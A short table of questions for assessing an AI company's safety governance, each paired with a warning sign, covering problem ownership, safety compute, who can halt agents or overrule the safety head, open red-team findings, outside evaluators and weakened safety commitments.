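| Question | Bad sign |
|---|---|
| Who owns this problem? | Two managers name each other, or the answer is "everyone" |
| How much compute did the owner request last quarter, and how much arrived? | The company gives a percentage without saying of what, or keeps no record of refusals |
| When did a warning last stop a test, a training run or a release? | Nobody can give a date, or every example followed a public incident |
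| What measurement will trigger the next safeguard, and how long will the safeguard take to build? | Models may reach the dangerous level before the safeguard is ready, or they already get full marks on the test |
| Who can stop an agent at three on a Sunday morning, and when did staff last practise it? | Only one person can, or there has never been a drill |
| Which serious red-team findings are still open? | The same finding appears before several launches and has no owner |
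| Who can overrule the head of safety, and what happened last time? | The executive responsible for the launch can, and the board didn't hear about it |
| What can outside evaluators see, and who approves what they publish? | They see only finished models, or the company can change their conclusions |
| Which safety promises has the company weakened in the past year, and why? | The wording changed and the company published no explanation |
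| Which foreseeable problems has the company decided not to work on yet, and what would change its mind? | There is no list, or nothing on it has a date or measurement for reconsidering |
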